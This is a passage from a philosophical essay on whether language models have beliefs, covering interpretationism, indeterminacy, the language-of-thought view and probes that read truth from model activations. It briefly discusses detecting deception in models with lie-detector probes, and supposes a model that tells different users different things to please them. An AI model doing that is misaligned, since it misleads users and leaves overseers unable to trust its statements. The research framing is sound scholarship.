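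If interpreters may use facts about a system's internals, interpretationism comes close to representationalism. The two still differ, because Lewis's and Chalmers's interpreters can use these facts without assuming that each belief has its own representation.

### The argument for indeterminacy

W. V. O. Quine, who taught Davidson, argued that even an ideal interpreter would be left with several equally good interpretations and no fact about which is correct. His best-known example concerns a translator who hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past.

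1. The translator's evidence is the speaker's observable behaviour, above all which sentences the speaker accepts or rejects in which circumstances.
2. This evidence fits more than one translation. "Gavagai" could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached parts of one.
3. There is nothing more to meaning than such behaviour. If the behaviour doesn't determine a correct translation, nothing else does.
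4. So there is no fact about which of these translations is correct.

Quine argued that a translator could not settle what "gavagai" means by pointing to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The translator must first translate "is the same as", and the speaker's phrase might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". A "yes" would then fit both "rabbit" and "rabbit part" as translations of "gavagai".

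Noam Chomsky objected that limited evidence about meaning doesn't show that there are no facts about it. Physical theories also go beyond their evidence, and nobody concludes that there are no physical facts. Quine replied that translation is different, because rival translations would remain even if we had a complete theory of nature. That reply depends on the third step, so someone who thinks that brain states help to determine what people mean can accept all of Quine's evidence and reject his conclusion.

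Davidson extended the argument from meaning to belief. An interpreter infers both from the same sentences, so a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. Suppose someone regularly calls emeralds "blue". They may use "blue" to mean green and correctly believe that emeralds are green, or they may use "blue" in the usual way and wrongly believe that emeralds are blue. Davidson held that no fact makes one interpretation right and the other wrong, provided the interpreter applies the chosen one consistently.

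Donald Davidson accepted that different interpretations of a speaker can fit the speaker's behaviour equally well. He thought this no more alarming than the choice between Fahrenheit and centigrade, which doesn't make temperature unreal. The comparison is less reassuring for someone listing what a person knows. Knowledge has to be true, so a speaker may know what colour emeralds are on one interpretation but not on another.

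### One claim, asserted and denied

Suppose a model answers in a quiz that nobody on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. When a user asks for a travel brochure, the same model describes the Wall as the only human structure visible from the Moon. On one interpretation, the model believes its quiz answer and is playing the part of a brochure writer. On another, it has no stable view and writes whatever fits the surrounding text.

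*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why such cases are harder with models than with animals. We can be fairly sure that a dog wants food, so we can infer from its behaviour whether it believes some has been left unattended. With a model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. A chatbot that only converses also has no actions besides what it says, so when two of its statements conflict, there may be no other behaviour to show which one reflects its belief.

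A tester could still collect relevant evidence. If the model is playing a role, the false claim should turn up in brochures and tall tales but not in encyclopedia entries. The model should also correct the brochure when the user asks whether everything in it is true. The tester should ask the same about brochures without mistakes, in case the model takes the question as a hint that something is wrong. If the model wants to help the user, it should drop the role when the answer matters, such as when the user is choosing a camera for a lunar lander. If the model has no stable view, its answer should change with details irrelevant to any role, such as the order of the options in the quiz.

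These tests might clearly favour one interpretation, but the results could also be mixed. Suppose the model corrects the brochure seven times out of ten. One interpreter could describe it as a believer that sometimes stays in character too long, and another as a system with no settled view that leans towards the truth. If the two descriptions predict its behaviour equally well, they are in what Dennett called "a tie for first" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He thought no other evidence could break such a tie.

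### Whether models are consistent enough to interpret

Lederman and Mahowald argue that beliefs, desires and intentions sometimes best explain how models behave. In their main example, a model asked for a story that gives a historical figure a new name calls Robespierre "Marion Starlight". A simple explanation of the story, and of how the model would answer questions about Marion Starlight, is that it intends the name to refer to Robespierre. If interpretationism is true, the success of that explanation is direct evidence that the model has intentions and beliefs. So anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have them. The conclusion is modest, since Lederman and Mahowald also attribute beliefs to rabbits and spiders. The example also doesn't help much with listing a model's beliefs, because a model could have some beliefs even if, for most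 of the particular beliefs we might ask about, there is no fact about whether it has them.

One of two obstacles that Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) consider in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* is that a model that only produces text may seem to do too little for anyone to interpret. They reply that a person who lived entirely through text could still have beliefs and desires, and that some models now control robots or work as agents. A coding agent, for example, breaks a task into parts, writes and tests the code, and changes its plan when something fails. It is natural to say that the agent believes a certain file contains the bug and wants the tests to pass.

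Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for caution. Users set the agent's goals, many agents start each session with no memory of the last one, and different stages of training may leave competing tendencies. The point about users seems the weakest, since employees also get many of their goals from someone else. The competing tendencies are a more serious problem, because an interpreter can infer an agent's beliefs from its actions only if its goals are reasonably unified.

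The other obstacle is instability. If small changes to a prompt produce very different behaviour, it is hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. Goldstein and Levinstein think this may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, and they suggest two replies.

On one view, each session creates a separate agent. The agent that plays chess on Tuesday wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another agent wrote on Monday. This makes each agent easier to interpret, but it also means there are as many lists of beliefs as there are sessions. An auditor who questions a model in one session has questioned only one agent, and needs a reason to think the agents the public uses will have the same beliefs.

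The other reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes, so it tells different users different things. This could be true, but then the model's statements are much weaker evidence of its beliefs. Like the claim that something is masking a disposition, this reply also needs independent support, such as a correct prediction of which users will hear which answer.

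Wilder, who worked on two of the studies of models' credences, shows why an interpreter can't choose just any beliefs that fit. Any behaviour makes sense if we attribute sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires. For example, we could explain why a model gives opposite answers on alternate days by saying it believes that the facts change at midnight. To rule out such interpretations, the interpreter needs a standard of rationality, an account of what a sensible agent would believe and do with the same information. Decision theory supplies one. Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's choices are sufficiently coherent, it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. We can then treat the probabilities in that calculation as the agent's credences.

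No person or model meets the standard perfectly, so an interpreter must also decide how much departure to tolerate. Wilder judges that, for the simple medical decisions Yamin and colleagues studied, strong models come close enough that it is useful to talk about their beliefs. The objection that models are too inconsistent to interpret is therefore much stronger for weak models, and for long conversations in which a model takes on different personas, than for a capable model making a simple decision.

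Wilder also asks who has the belief when personas disagree. The believer could be the underlying model, the model with a particular set of instructions, or the model together with a whole conversation. In the Great Wall case, an interpreter who assigns beliefs to conversations may find two consistent believers where one who assigns them to the underlying model finds a single inconsistent believer.

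### Whether anything can restore a unique record

A 2026 conference paper, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, uses indeterminacy to challenge Chalmers's proposal for logging a system's thoughts. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well, there may be no unique sequence of attitudes for a log to record. The log's contents would then depend on the interpreter's choices. The paper concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

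The argument shows that a unique record isn't guaranteed, but not how often uniqueness fails. If a model consistently answers that Paris is the capital of France, for example, it is hard to think of a good rival interpretation.

Lewis would have looked for more constraints. He thought that if two interpretations fully satisfied the known principles and still disagreed about Karl's beliefs, this would show only that we had not yet found all the principles. He later added a preference for natural properties, which favours "rabbit" over "undetached rabbit part". That preference doesn't help with the Great Wall case, because both interpretations of the model use the same ordinary concepts.

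Lewis also accepted that when no interpretation fits perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, as with a compulsive thief whose desires are confused. Models seem likely to produce this indeterminacy, since their behaviour rarely fits a rational agent exactly, and Lewis's faith in undiscovered principles doesn't remove it. *Of Mice and Madmen* makes a more radical criticism. Lewis defined an individual's mental states largely by what is statistically normal for its population, and the paper argues that, as a result, some interpretation will give anyone any consistent set of beliefs and desires. It is also unclear what population a model belongs to.

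New constraints also need a justification beyond producing a single answer. Lewis took his constraints from common sense about people, but common sense offers little guidance on whether two conversations with one model involve one believer or two.

Another reply is to use more internal evidence. If researchers found an internal state that reliably accompanied statements the model treats as false, and this state was active while the model wrote about the Wall in the brochure, that would favour the role-playing interpretation. But the state would also need interpreting. It might track what the model takes to be false or what quizmasters usually mark as wrong, and researchers would have to test it on cases where the two differ. A strict follower of Dennett can't use such evidence to choose between interpretations that fit all the behaviour equally well, because on that view beliefs are patterns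 in behaviour. Lewis and Chalmers can use it, though neither claims that it will always be enough.

The remaining option is to record only what all good interpretations share. This handles some of philosophers' stranger examples fairly well. Davidson pointed out that we could take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" would still be true in exactly the same circumstances. If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, both interpretations attribute the same belief, and the list needs no change. The emerald example is different because emeralds could be green without being blue, so the belief about their colour would have to come off the list.

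### A list relative to an interpretation

Here is how three entries might look for the model that wrote the brochure, if the two interpretations of it really are equally good.

| Proposition | If the model was playing a role | If it has no stable view | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Believes it | Believes it | Yes |
| The Great Wall is in China | Believes it | Believes it | Yes |
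| Nobody on the Moon could see the Great Wall with the naked eye | Believes it | Neither believes nor disbelieves it | No |

The length of the shared list depends on which interpretations count as good. If the compiler accepts looser ones, there will be more disagreements and fewer shared entries, so the compiler has to publish the standard along with the list. Any entry outside the shared part also needs a label naming the interpretation it depends on. Such an entry can't always be translated into another interpretation. The belief about the Great Wall, for example, has no counterpart on the other interpretation.

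An auditor can report an error rate for the shared entries, since there is a fact about each one to get right or wrong. If the interpretations really are tied over the Great Wall claim, an auditor would make no mistake by reporting either that the model believes it or that it doesn't. The auditor should put such cases in a separate category and leave out any that further testing could settle.

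## Is a belief a representation stored inside the system?

Two interpretations of a model may predict its behaviour equally well but differ over what is stored inside it, so a representationalist can still say that one of them is wrong. A model that always answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France could still lack the belief that Paris is the capital, if nothing inside it represents that fact, or if the representation plays none of the roles of a belief, such as helping to produce answers and serving as a premise in reasoning.

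### Sentences in the head

The best-known version of the view comes from Jerry Fodor, who argued in a 1975 book that people think in an internal language, often called Mentalese. Its words, such as one for whales and one for mammals, combine into sentences whose meaning depends on the words and their arrangement. Someone who believes that whales are mammals has a Mentalese sentence with that meaning. They can combine it with a sentence meaning that Moby Dick is a whale to produce a third, meaning that Moby Dick is a mammal.

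The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* sets out Fodor's definition of belief. A person believes that *p* if and only if they stand in the belief relation to some mental representation *S* that means that *p*. Philosophers usually say that *S* is in the person's "belief box", which is shorthand for what *S* does in the person's thinking. For example, if *S* means that there is orange juice in the refrigerator, a thirsty person with *S* in their belief box will go to the refrigerator, but with *S* in their "desire box" they will go to the shop.

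The language agent in the simulated town comes close to fitting this view, because its goals and memories are sentences in a text file. A language model on its own has no such file, so a follower of Fodor would have to find the sentences in its weights and activations.

Nobody has a stored sentence for everything they believe. Most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, though few have thought about it. Fodor therefore restricted the theory to beliefs that affect someone's reasoning or decisions, with the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation".

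Dennett objected to the theory that beliefs are stored representations with the example of a chess program. The designer of a rival program said that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful, since an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, but nothing in the program had that content. Fodor replied by distinguishing representations from the rules for handling them. The program represents positions on the board, and its tendency to bring the queen out early results from how it processes those positions, without consulting a rule about queens. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it means that an inventory of the program's representations would omit this tendency, which is what an opponent most wants to know about.

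### Why thought might need a language

Fodor's two main arguments start from what people can think. The first is that thought is productive. Anyone who can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter can also think that she gave it to John's daughter's daughter, and so on without limit, even though a brain is finite. A finite stock of words and rules for combining them would explain this ability. Critics reply that nobody ever has infinitely many thoughts, so people may not have an unlimited ability that needs explaining.

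The second argument is from systematicity, and it doesn't assume that people can think infinitely many thoughts. People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If the first thought is a sentence with separate parts for John, loving and Mary, the second needs only the same parts in a different order. If each thought were a single unstructured state, it would be a coincidence that people who can have one can also have the other.

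In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn turned these arguments against connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with networks of simple connected units, from which today's language models descend. They accepted that someone could build a network able to represent both John loving Mary and Mary loving John. But they argued that someone could just as easily build one able to represent only the first, so being a network doesn't explain why a mind's thought is systematic. They thought the explanation requires sentence-like representations, which the network only implements.

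One answer is that systematicity may come from somewhere other than the system's design. Some philosophers suggest evolution. For a language model, a more obvious source is the training text, where countless names appear both before and after countless verbs. Another answer, from Paul Smolensky, David Chalmers, Tim van Gelder and others, is that a network can represent structure without containing the parts separately. It might encode "John loves Mary" as one list of numbers. No part of the list stands for John, but a further calculation can recover who loves whom. Fodor doubted that such codes could explain systematic reasoning. Murat Aydede responded that a network whose operations are sensitive to this structure may still count as having a language of thought. If he is right, a model could have Mentalese sentences that nobody would recognise by looking for their words.

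The reversal failures differ from failures of systematicity. The systematic counterpart of "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" is "Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's mother", which is false but thinkable. The models failed to get from her name to his within a single fact. This counts against the idea that they store a sentence naming both people, since one such sentence should let them find either name from the other. It doesn't refute the idea, because stored information can be easy to look up in only one direction. A paper phone book lists every name with its number, but it is very hard to use to find the name that goes with a number.

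More recent defenders rely less on what is possible in principle. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, describe six features that tend to occur together in language-like systems:

- separable parts
- parts that keep their identity in different roles, as "Abdel" does in "Abdel drove Louise" and "Louise drove Abdel"
- predicates that combine with subjects to give something true or false
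- logical operators such as "not" and "if"
- automatic inferences that depend on the form of the thoughts
- a capacity for abstract content, such as justice

Experimenters can test for these features separately. For example, people take longer on average to reject a false conclusion when it follows validly from the premises, even if their task is only to judge whether it is true. This suggests that they register the argument's logical form without trying to. Some systems may have only a few of the features, which would make it unclear whether they have a language of thought.

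### What gives a representation its content

Nobody inside a head or a computer reads the stored sentences, so something other than a reader must give them their meaning. One candidate is the information a state carries. A tree's rings carry information about its age because their number varies with it. But if a state meant whatever it varied with, it could hardly ever be wrong, and beliefs are often wrong.

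Fred Dretske's solution appeals to functions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his view, an organism represents that *p* if it has a subsystem whose function is to enter a certain state only if *p*, and the subsystem is in that state. For example, some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north points downwards, so the magnets steer the bacteria into deeper water, away from oxygen that is toxic to them. The magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. If someone moved a bacterium to the southern hemisphere, its magnets would keep that function but steer it upwards, and so misrepresent where there is little oxygen.

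Dretske didn't think that these bacteria have beliefs. He thought that to have beliefs, an organism needs many such subsystems, some of them acquired by learning, working together to guide its behaviour. He regarded exactly how many, and of what kind, as mostly a matter of terminology.

Training might give functions to a model's internal states, but it can be hard to say which ones. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark, because every photograph of a horse in its training data happened to have one. In those photographs, a state that responds to the watermark also carries information about horses. Its function could be to indicate horses, as the developers wanted, or to indicate watermarks, which are what it detects. Testing the classifier on a photograph of a horse without the watermark would show how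 it behaves, but not which function the state has.

Another candidate for what gives a state its content is how the system uses it. On this view, a state means that it is raining partly because it leads to the conclusion that the streets are wet and, in someone who wants to stay dry, to carrying an umbrella. Use helps to explain why a state that varies with the rain but affects nothing is not a belief about rain. However, if every inference contributes to content, this view leads back to holism, on which Ani's and Sanjay's beliefs about salmon differ. Use inside the system also doesn't connect a state to the world. Two programs could perform identical operations on identical symbols while one keeps track of trains and the other keeps track of planes.

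One appealing view is that a state in a model represents that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if the state carries that information and the model uses it when answering questions or planning trips. The model would get the information from text. If Gustave Eiffel had built his tower in Lyon, people would have written different sentences about it, and training on them would have produced different weights. A probe can at best show that the information is present, so an auditor needs separate evidence that the model uses it.

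### Maps

David Lewis, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, and Elisabeth Camp have argued that some or all of our representations could be more like maps than sentences. Maps, like sentences, are productive, because their elements can be arranged in endlessly many ways. They are also systematic, because a system of mapping that can show a river north of a mountain can also show the mountain north of the river.

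Maps and sentences differ in how they are updated. Suppose an explorer learns that a mountain is 20 km north of a river instead of 15 km. Moving the mountain on a map also changes its distance and direction from everything else, such as the north coast and an oasis. An explorer who keeps a notebook of sentences can correct one sentence without changing the others, but then has to work out the consequences one by one. People often seem to update many beliefs at once without effort, which favours the view that beliefs are stored like maps. They also sometimes fail to update and end up contradicting themselves, which favours the view that beliefs are stored like sentences, because a single map can't easily put a mountain in two places.

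Maps are poor at leaving details unspecified. The sentence "There are some lakes east of the mountain" doesn't specify their number or shape, but a mapmaker normally has to draw a particular number. There is also no obvious way to draw the belief that if the ferry is late, either the bus will wait for it or the passengers will have to walk. For this reason, many cognitive scientists think minds use several formats, and Fodor himself allowed for mental images alongside Mentalese.

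Paul Churchland proposed a kind of map that suits neural networks. Each unit's activation is one coordinate, so the activations of a thousand-unit layer specify a point in a thousand-dimensional space. In a network that classifies faces, similar faces are close together, typical male and female faces form separate regions, and ambiguous faces fall near the border. *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, on the Blog of the APA, argues that language models contain maps of the same sort, built from patterns in text, and that a model's knowledge of the world consists of these maps. This may be a good account of a model's concepts, but how it would account for particular beliefs is less clear. If a map places Paris near Lyon and groups capitals in their own region, we still need a rule for reading the map before we can say that it represents Paris as the capital of France.

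### An argument that such networks have no beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if memory works like certain networks, beliefs do not exist.

1. Everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate items with their own contents, which a person can gain or lose one at a time and which can act one at a time.
2. In a network that stores everything in the same weights, there is no separate item for each proposition.
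3. So if human memory is such a network, it contains nothing that fits the everyday idea of a belief.
4. The mismatch is so great that we should then conclude that there are no beliefs, as chemists concluded that there is no phlogiston, the substance that burning things were once supposed to release.

To support the first step, they point out that we can sensibly say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys were in the refrigerator. We can also sensibly ask which belief led someone to a conclusion. For example, Inspector Clouseau hears a butler claim to have spent the night at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to infer that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about whether he used one, the other or both.

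To illustrate the second step, they built a small network with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. The input for "Dogs have fur" was a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for dogs and eight for having fur. They trained the network on ten true propositions and six false ones, until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither was in the training set. A fully connected network of this size has only 73 adjustable numbers, but no single one of them stores the fact that dogs have fur. Many of them contribute to every answer, so it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information about cats played a part in an answer about dogs.

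Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra proposition. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because networks trained separately can end up with different weights even when they learn the same things. A better test would have been to teach "Fish have eggs" to the first network and see which weights changed. But the point about shared weights doesn't depend on this comparison.

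### Replies to the argument

The paper concludes that people have no beliefs if human memory is such a network, but it takes no position on whether human memory is one. Someone sure that people have beliefs can accept the reasoning and conclude that human memory isn't such a network. A language model certainly is a network, so someone who thinks it has beliefs has to find something wrong with another step of the argument.

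The separate items may exist but be hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, so that nobody inspecting the memory could locate the sentence. Someone who understood the system could still delete that sentence and leave the rest. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that discovering such a hidden code in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to find one. Researchers have since looked for something similar in language models by using probes and editing weights.

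Other critics looked for beliefs in the activations. When the small network received "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units took the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each proposition produced its own set of four. That pattern might be the belief, but it exists only while the network is processing that input, so it could at most be an occurrent belief. People have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it. A standing belief like this might instead be the network's disposition to produce the pattern. That disposition lasts, but it depends on the same weights as all the others, so we still can't say that one belief was active and another idle when Clouseau drew his conclusion.

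Andy Clark tried to recover this distinction by asking what a person would have done without a given belief. Someone who sees a car crash and calls an ambulance wouldn't have called if they hadn't believed there had been a crash, but would still have called if they hadn't believed that cats have fur. So, however beliefs are stored, only the belief about the crash caused the call. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, replies that the test fails when a person has another belief that could have led to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau used only his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so Clark's test would wrongly imply that the belief about the train played no part. The test therefore isn't a general definition, though it may still work in ordinary cases like the crash.

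Dispositionalists and followers of Dennett can reject the first step. If having beliefs means behaving in the right way, then a system that behaves that way has beliefs, whatever we discover about how it stores information. But they must then explain what we are asking when we ask which belief Clouseau used.

The last step is also doubtful. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody says Copernicus and Galileo showed that the planets he described don't exist. In 1990 Stich and his colleagues thought that beliefs in such a network would be more like phlogiston, which doesn't exist, than like planets. A year later Stich had come to think that when a theory is seriously mistaken, there is often no fact about whether its terms refer to anything. If so, it is more useful to ask which features of belief a model's internal states have than whether they are really beliefs.

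### Tacit knowledge

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies described a middle case between storing a rule as a sentence and merely behaving in line with it. The behaviour of a network that tells cats from dogs may fit the rule that pointed ears mean a cat and the rule that slit pupils mean a cat equally well. Its behaviour on those animals doesn't show which rule, if either, describes what goes on inside it. Davies reserved the term tacit knowledge for rules that are not stated anywhere in the system but that correspond to a real cause of its behaviour.

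Budding explains his three conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin".

1. **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs have meanings. Here the inputs are about landmarks and the outputs name cities.
2. **Causal systematicity.** Inputs that share a pattern of meaning reach their outputs through a common cause. One mechanism handles "The Eiffel Tower is located in", "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" and every other prompt about the tower, and another handles prompts about the Brandenburg Gate.
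3. **Syntactic structure.** The inputs that belong together share a property that sets off their common mechanism. "Syntactic" refers here to physical properties and not to grammar. For example, one unit might be active whenever the input mentions the Eiffel Tower.

A network that had memorised each prompt separately could give all the same answers but fail the second condition. An experimenter could distinguish it from a network with a common mechanism for the Eiffel Tower by interfering with each. Disturbing the common mechanism should change the answers to all prompts about the tower and leave answers about the Brandenburg Gate unchanged. In the network that memorised, disturbing the connection between one prompt and its answer would change only that answer.

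Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail the third condition. In such a network, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs slightly from the one in "a cup of coffee". If the inputs about coffee have no property in common, nothing ensures that they set off the same mechanism, so the network also fails the second condition.

Budding replies that the shared property need not be identical across inputs. Language models turn words into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that can be treated as positions in a space, and words with similar meanings get nearby positions. That similarity may be enough for the same mechanism to process them. The first layer of a typical model gives a token the same embedding wherever it occurs, and later layers adjust it to the context. A model may therefore come close to meeting Davies's original condition for prompts that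 contain the words "Eiffel Tower". Budding's weaker condition matters more for prompts that describe the tower without naming it, such as one about "the iron tower from the 1889 World's Fair".

Close embeddings make a common mechanism possible but don't establish that there is one. The embeddings of the Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are probably also close, since both are famous European monuments, but the network has to treat them differently. The second condition therefore needs its own evidence. Budding finds some in experiments that edited facts in an early model, but calls it preliminary.

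It is also debatable whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France seems to require some idea of what a capital is, and a person can use the fact for many purposes, while a mechanism of Davies's kind might only complete one type of sentence. But if models do have such mechanisms, the second step of the argument against beliefs is false of them, at least for the facts those mechanisms handle. This is because a mechanism that handles only the Eiffel Tower is a separate item that can act, and be lost, on its own.

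### Copying out what is stored

A model's beliefs would be easiest to list if they were stored in a sentence-like form. Someone who had deciphered the model's Mentalese could print the contents of its belief box line by line, including sentences nobody had thought to ask about. They would have to be sure they had the right box, since a model might also store sentences about what happens in novels. The printout would not include the belief that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but it might include enough for a reader to work that out.

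Beliefs are harder to list if they are stored in the form of a map. A map of 100 towns contains 100 positions, which determine 4,950 distances between pairs of towns, as well as directions and which towns lie between others. An auditor can check any one of these facts by measuring the map. But there is no natural way to count them all, so someone compiling a list would do better to hand over the map with a key to its symbols. A space of a thousand dimensions, such as a language model might use, does not come with a key.

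If a model has tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, an inventory could have one line for each common mechanism. But to find a mechanism by interfering with the model, a researcher first has to guess which prompts use the same one.

Fully distributed storage is hard to inventory. None of the small network's 73 numbers is specifically about dogs. To find out what the network has stored, someone would have to feed in propositions and record the outputs, as a dispositionalist would do without looking inside. Each input is 16 ones and zeros, so a computer could try all 65,536 possibilities, but no computer could try every prompt for a language model. Even the small network's complete table of outputs would be hard to read as a list of what it had learned. For example, the first network would produce a number for "Fish have eggs", which nobody had taught it, and nothing in its weights marks that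 answer as a guess.

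## What have researchers found when they looked for beliefs inside models?

Nobody can read a language model's billions of weights and tell what it has learned. So some researchers measure the model's activations to see whether true statements produce different ones from false statements. Others change the activations or weights to see whether they can alter one fact the model has learned without affecting the rest.

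### Training a probe

To build a probe that detects truth, a researcher takes four steps.

1. Collect statements that are clearly true or clearly false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country".
2. Feed each statement to the model and record one layer's activations at the last word. Information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so in "The earth is round" the activations for "round" are the first that could reflect the whole sentence.
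3. Adjust the probe until it turns the activations for true statements into numbers near 1, and those for false statements into numbers near 0. The probe never receives the statements themselves.
4. Test the probe on a new subject, such as animals if the training statements were about cities and companies.

Probing a model resembles working out what someone is thinking from a brain scan. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each point in a typical scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas a probe receives the exact value of every unit. In one experiment it describes, Bürger and colleagues used activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small model, to tell unambiguous truths from falsehoods with 94% accuracy.

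A score like that doesn't show that the model treats the statements as true or false, because the probe may have learned the distinction on its own from superficial features of the text that leave traces in the activations. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a check that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, in which the same kind of probe is trained on a control task, such as reproducing labels assigned to words at random. The model can't have encoded random labels, so a probe that does well on them must be memorising. The gap between the probe's scores on the two tasks, called selectivity, is better evidence than the score on the real task alone.

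Even if the information is in the activations, the model may not use it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare a probe to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can forecast prices accurately by reversing everything the uncle says. These forecasts come entirely from the uncle's information, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when buying shares.

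### Two early probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested two of the first truth probes on LLaMA 30b, a model from early 2023. One of them, Azaria and Mitchell's, learned from labelled statements and was right 69 to 97% of the time on subjects left out of its training. But hardly any of the statements contained a negation, so Levinstein and Herrmann added some that did, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on scientific facts fell from 81–83%, depending on the layer, to 37–41%.

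Guessing would have scored about 50%. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored below 20%, because it would have misclassified the negation of nearly every statement it got right. These probes' scores fit neither pattern, and it is hard to say what they were detecting. Further training on the original scientific facts and on negated statements about companies raised their accuracy on negated scientific facts to only 53–60%.

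The other probe, which Burns and colleagues had designed, needs no labels. It reads the activations for a statement and for its negation, and gives them scores *p* and *q*. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

(1 − *p* − *q*)² + min(*p*, *q*)²

The first term is smallest when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second penalises a probe that gives both statements 0.5 and so doesn't favour either. The total is zero when one statement scores 1 and the other 0.

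But it is also zero for a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with "not". Levinstein and Herrmann's probes learned to do almost this. At the model's last layer, the average score was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one. The probes' accuracy was between 50 and 57%. Burns and colleagues had reported accuracies above 80% on many datasets, but their pairs were mostly longer texts, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. They had also adjusted the activations to hide which member of a pair was which, and the same adjustment didn't work on Levinstein and Herrmann's simpler sentences.

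Training on more examples with "not" would probably have produced better probes, but there is a wider problem. Researchers can train and test probes only on statements whose truth they are sure of, and on those statements truth coincides with many other properties, such as being widely believed or appearing in textbooks. A probe that detected what textbooks say would pass the tests but mislead anyone who used it to find out whether the model accepts a textbook error.

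### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) responds to these failures by proposing four conditions, each with a way to test it.

1. **Accuracy.** The representation should be right about settled questions that the model's training ought to have taught it. A tester runs the probe on such questions.
2. **Coherence.** Its verdicts should fit together and survive rewording. A tester compares the readings for "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup", or for a statement and its negation. The tester needn't know the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent representation won't mark it as both even and odd.
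3. **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the activations should work across subjects. A tester trains a probe on the locations of cities and tries it on the sizes of numbers.
4. **Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it decides what to write. A tester alters the representation and checks whether the answers get worse. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If the tester shifts the activations for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should recommend something else, such as a newspaper.

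A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. The accuracy condition resembles the principle of charity, because it rests on the assumption that a successful model is right about most simple things. Herrmann and Levinstein say they include uniformity to make the representation useful to researchers. A model that tracked truth in one way for cities and in another for numbers might still have beliefs about both, but a probe trained on cities couldn't read its beliefs about numbers. Uniformity is therefore a sensible requirement for an audit, even though it is questionable as a requirement for belief.

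Use is the hardest to test, for a reason close to Chisholm's. True beliefs help a model whether its goal is to inform its user or to deceive them, so a tester who doesn't know the goal can't say exactly how the model's answers should change.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied all four conditions using linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. The fixed numbers define a direction in activation space, and true statements should lie further along it than false ones. Some probes read the running total of activations that the model keeps for each token, and others read single attention heads, which move information between tokens.

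Large models did well on accuracy. The models' behaviour reliably changed when Mendozza and Søgaard shifted activations along the direction a probe had found, which is evidence that the models use that direction. Probes trained on varied data found directions that held across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate. Results were especially encouraging for single attention heads.

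Evidence that a model uses a representation is the least straightforward, because pushing the model's internal activations hard enough in almost any direction will change what it writes. The evidence is stronger if an equally hard push in a random direction has less effect, and if the model's answers change as we would expect if its belief had changed.

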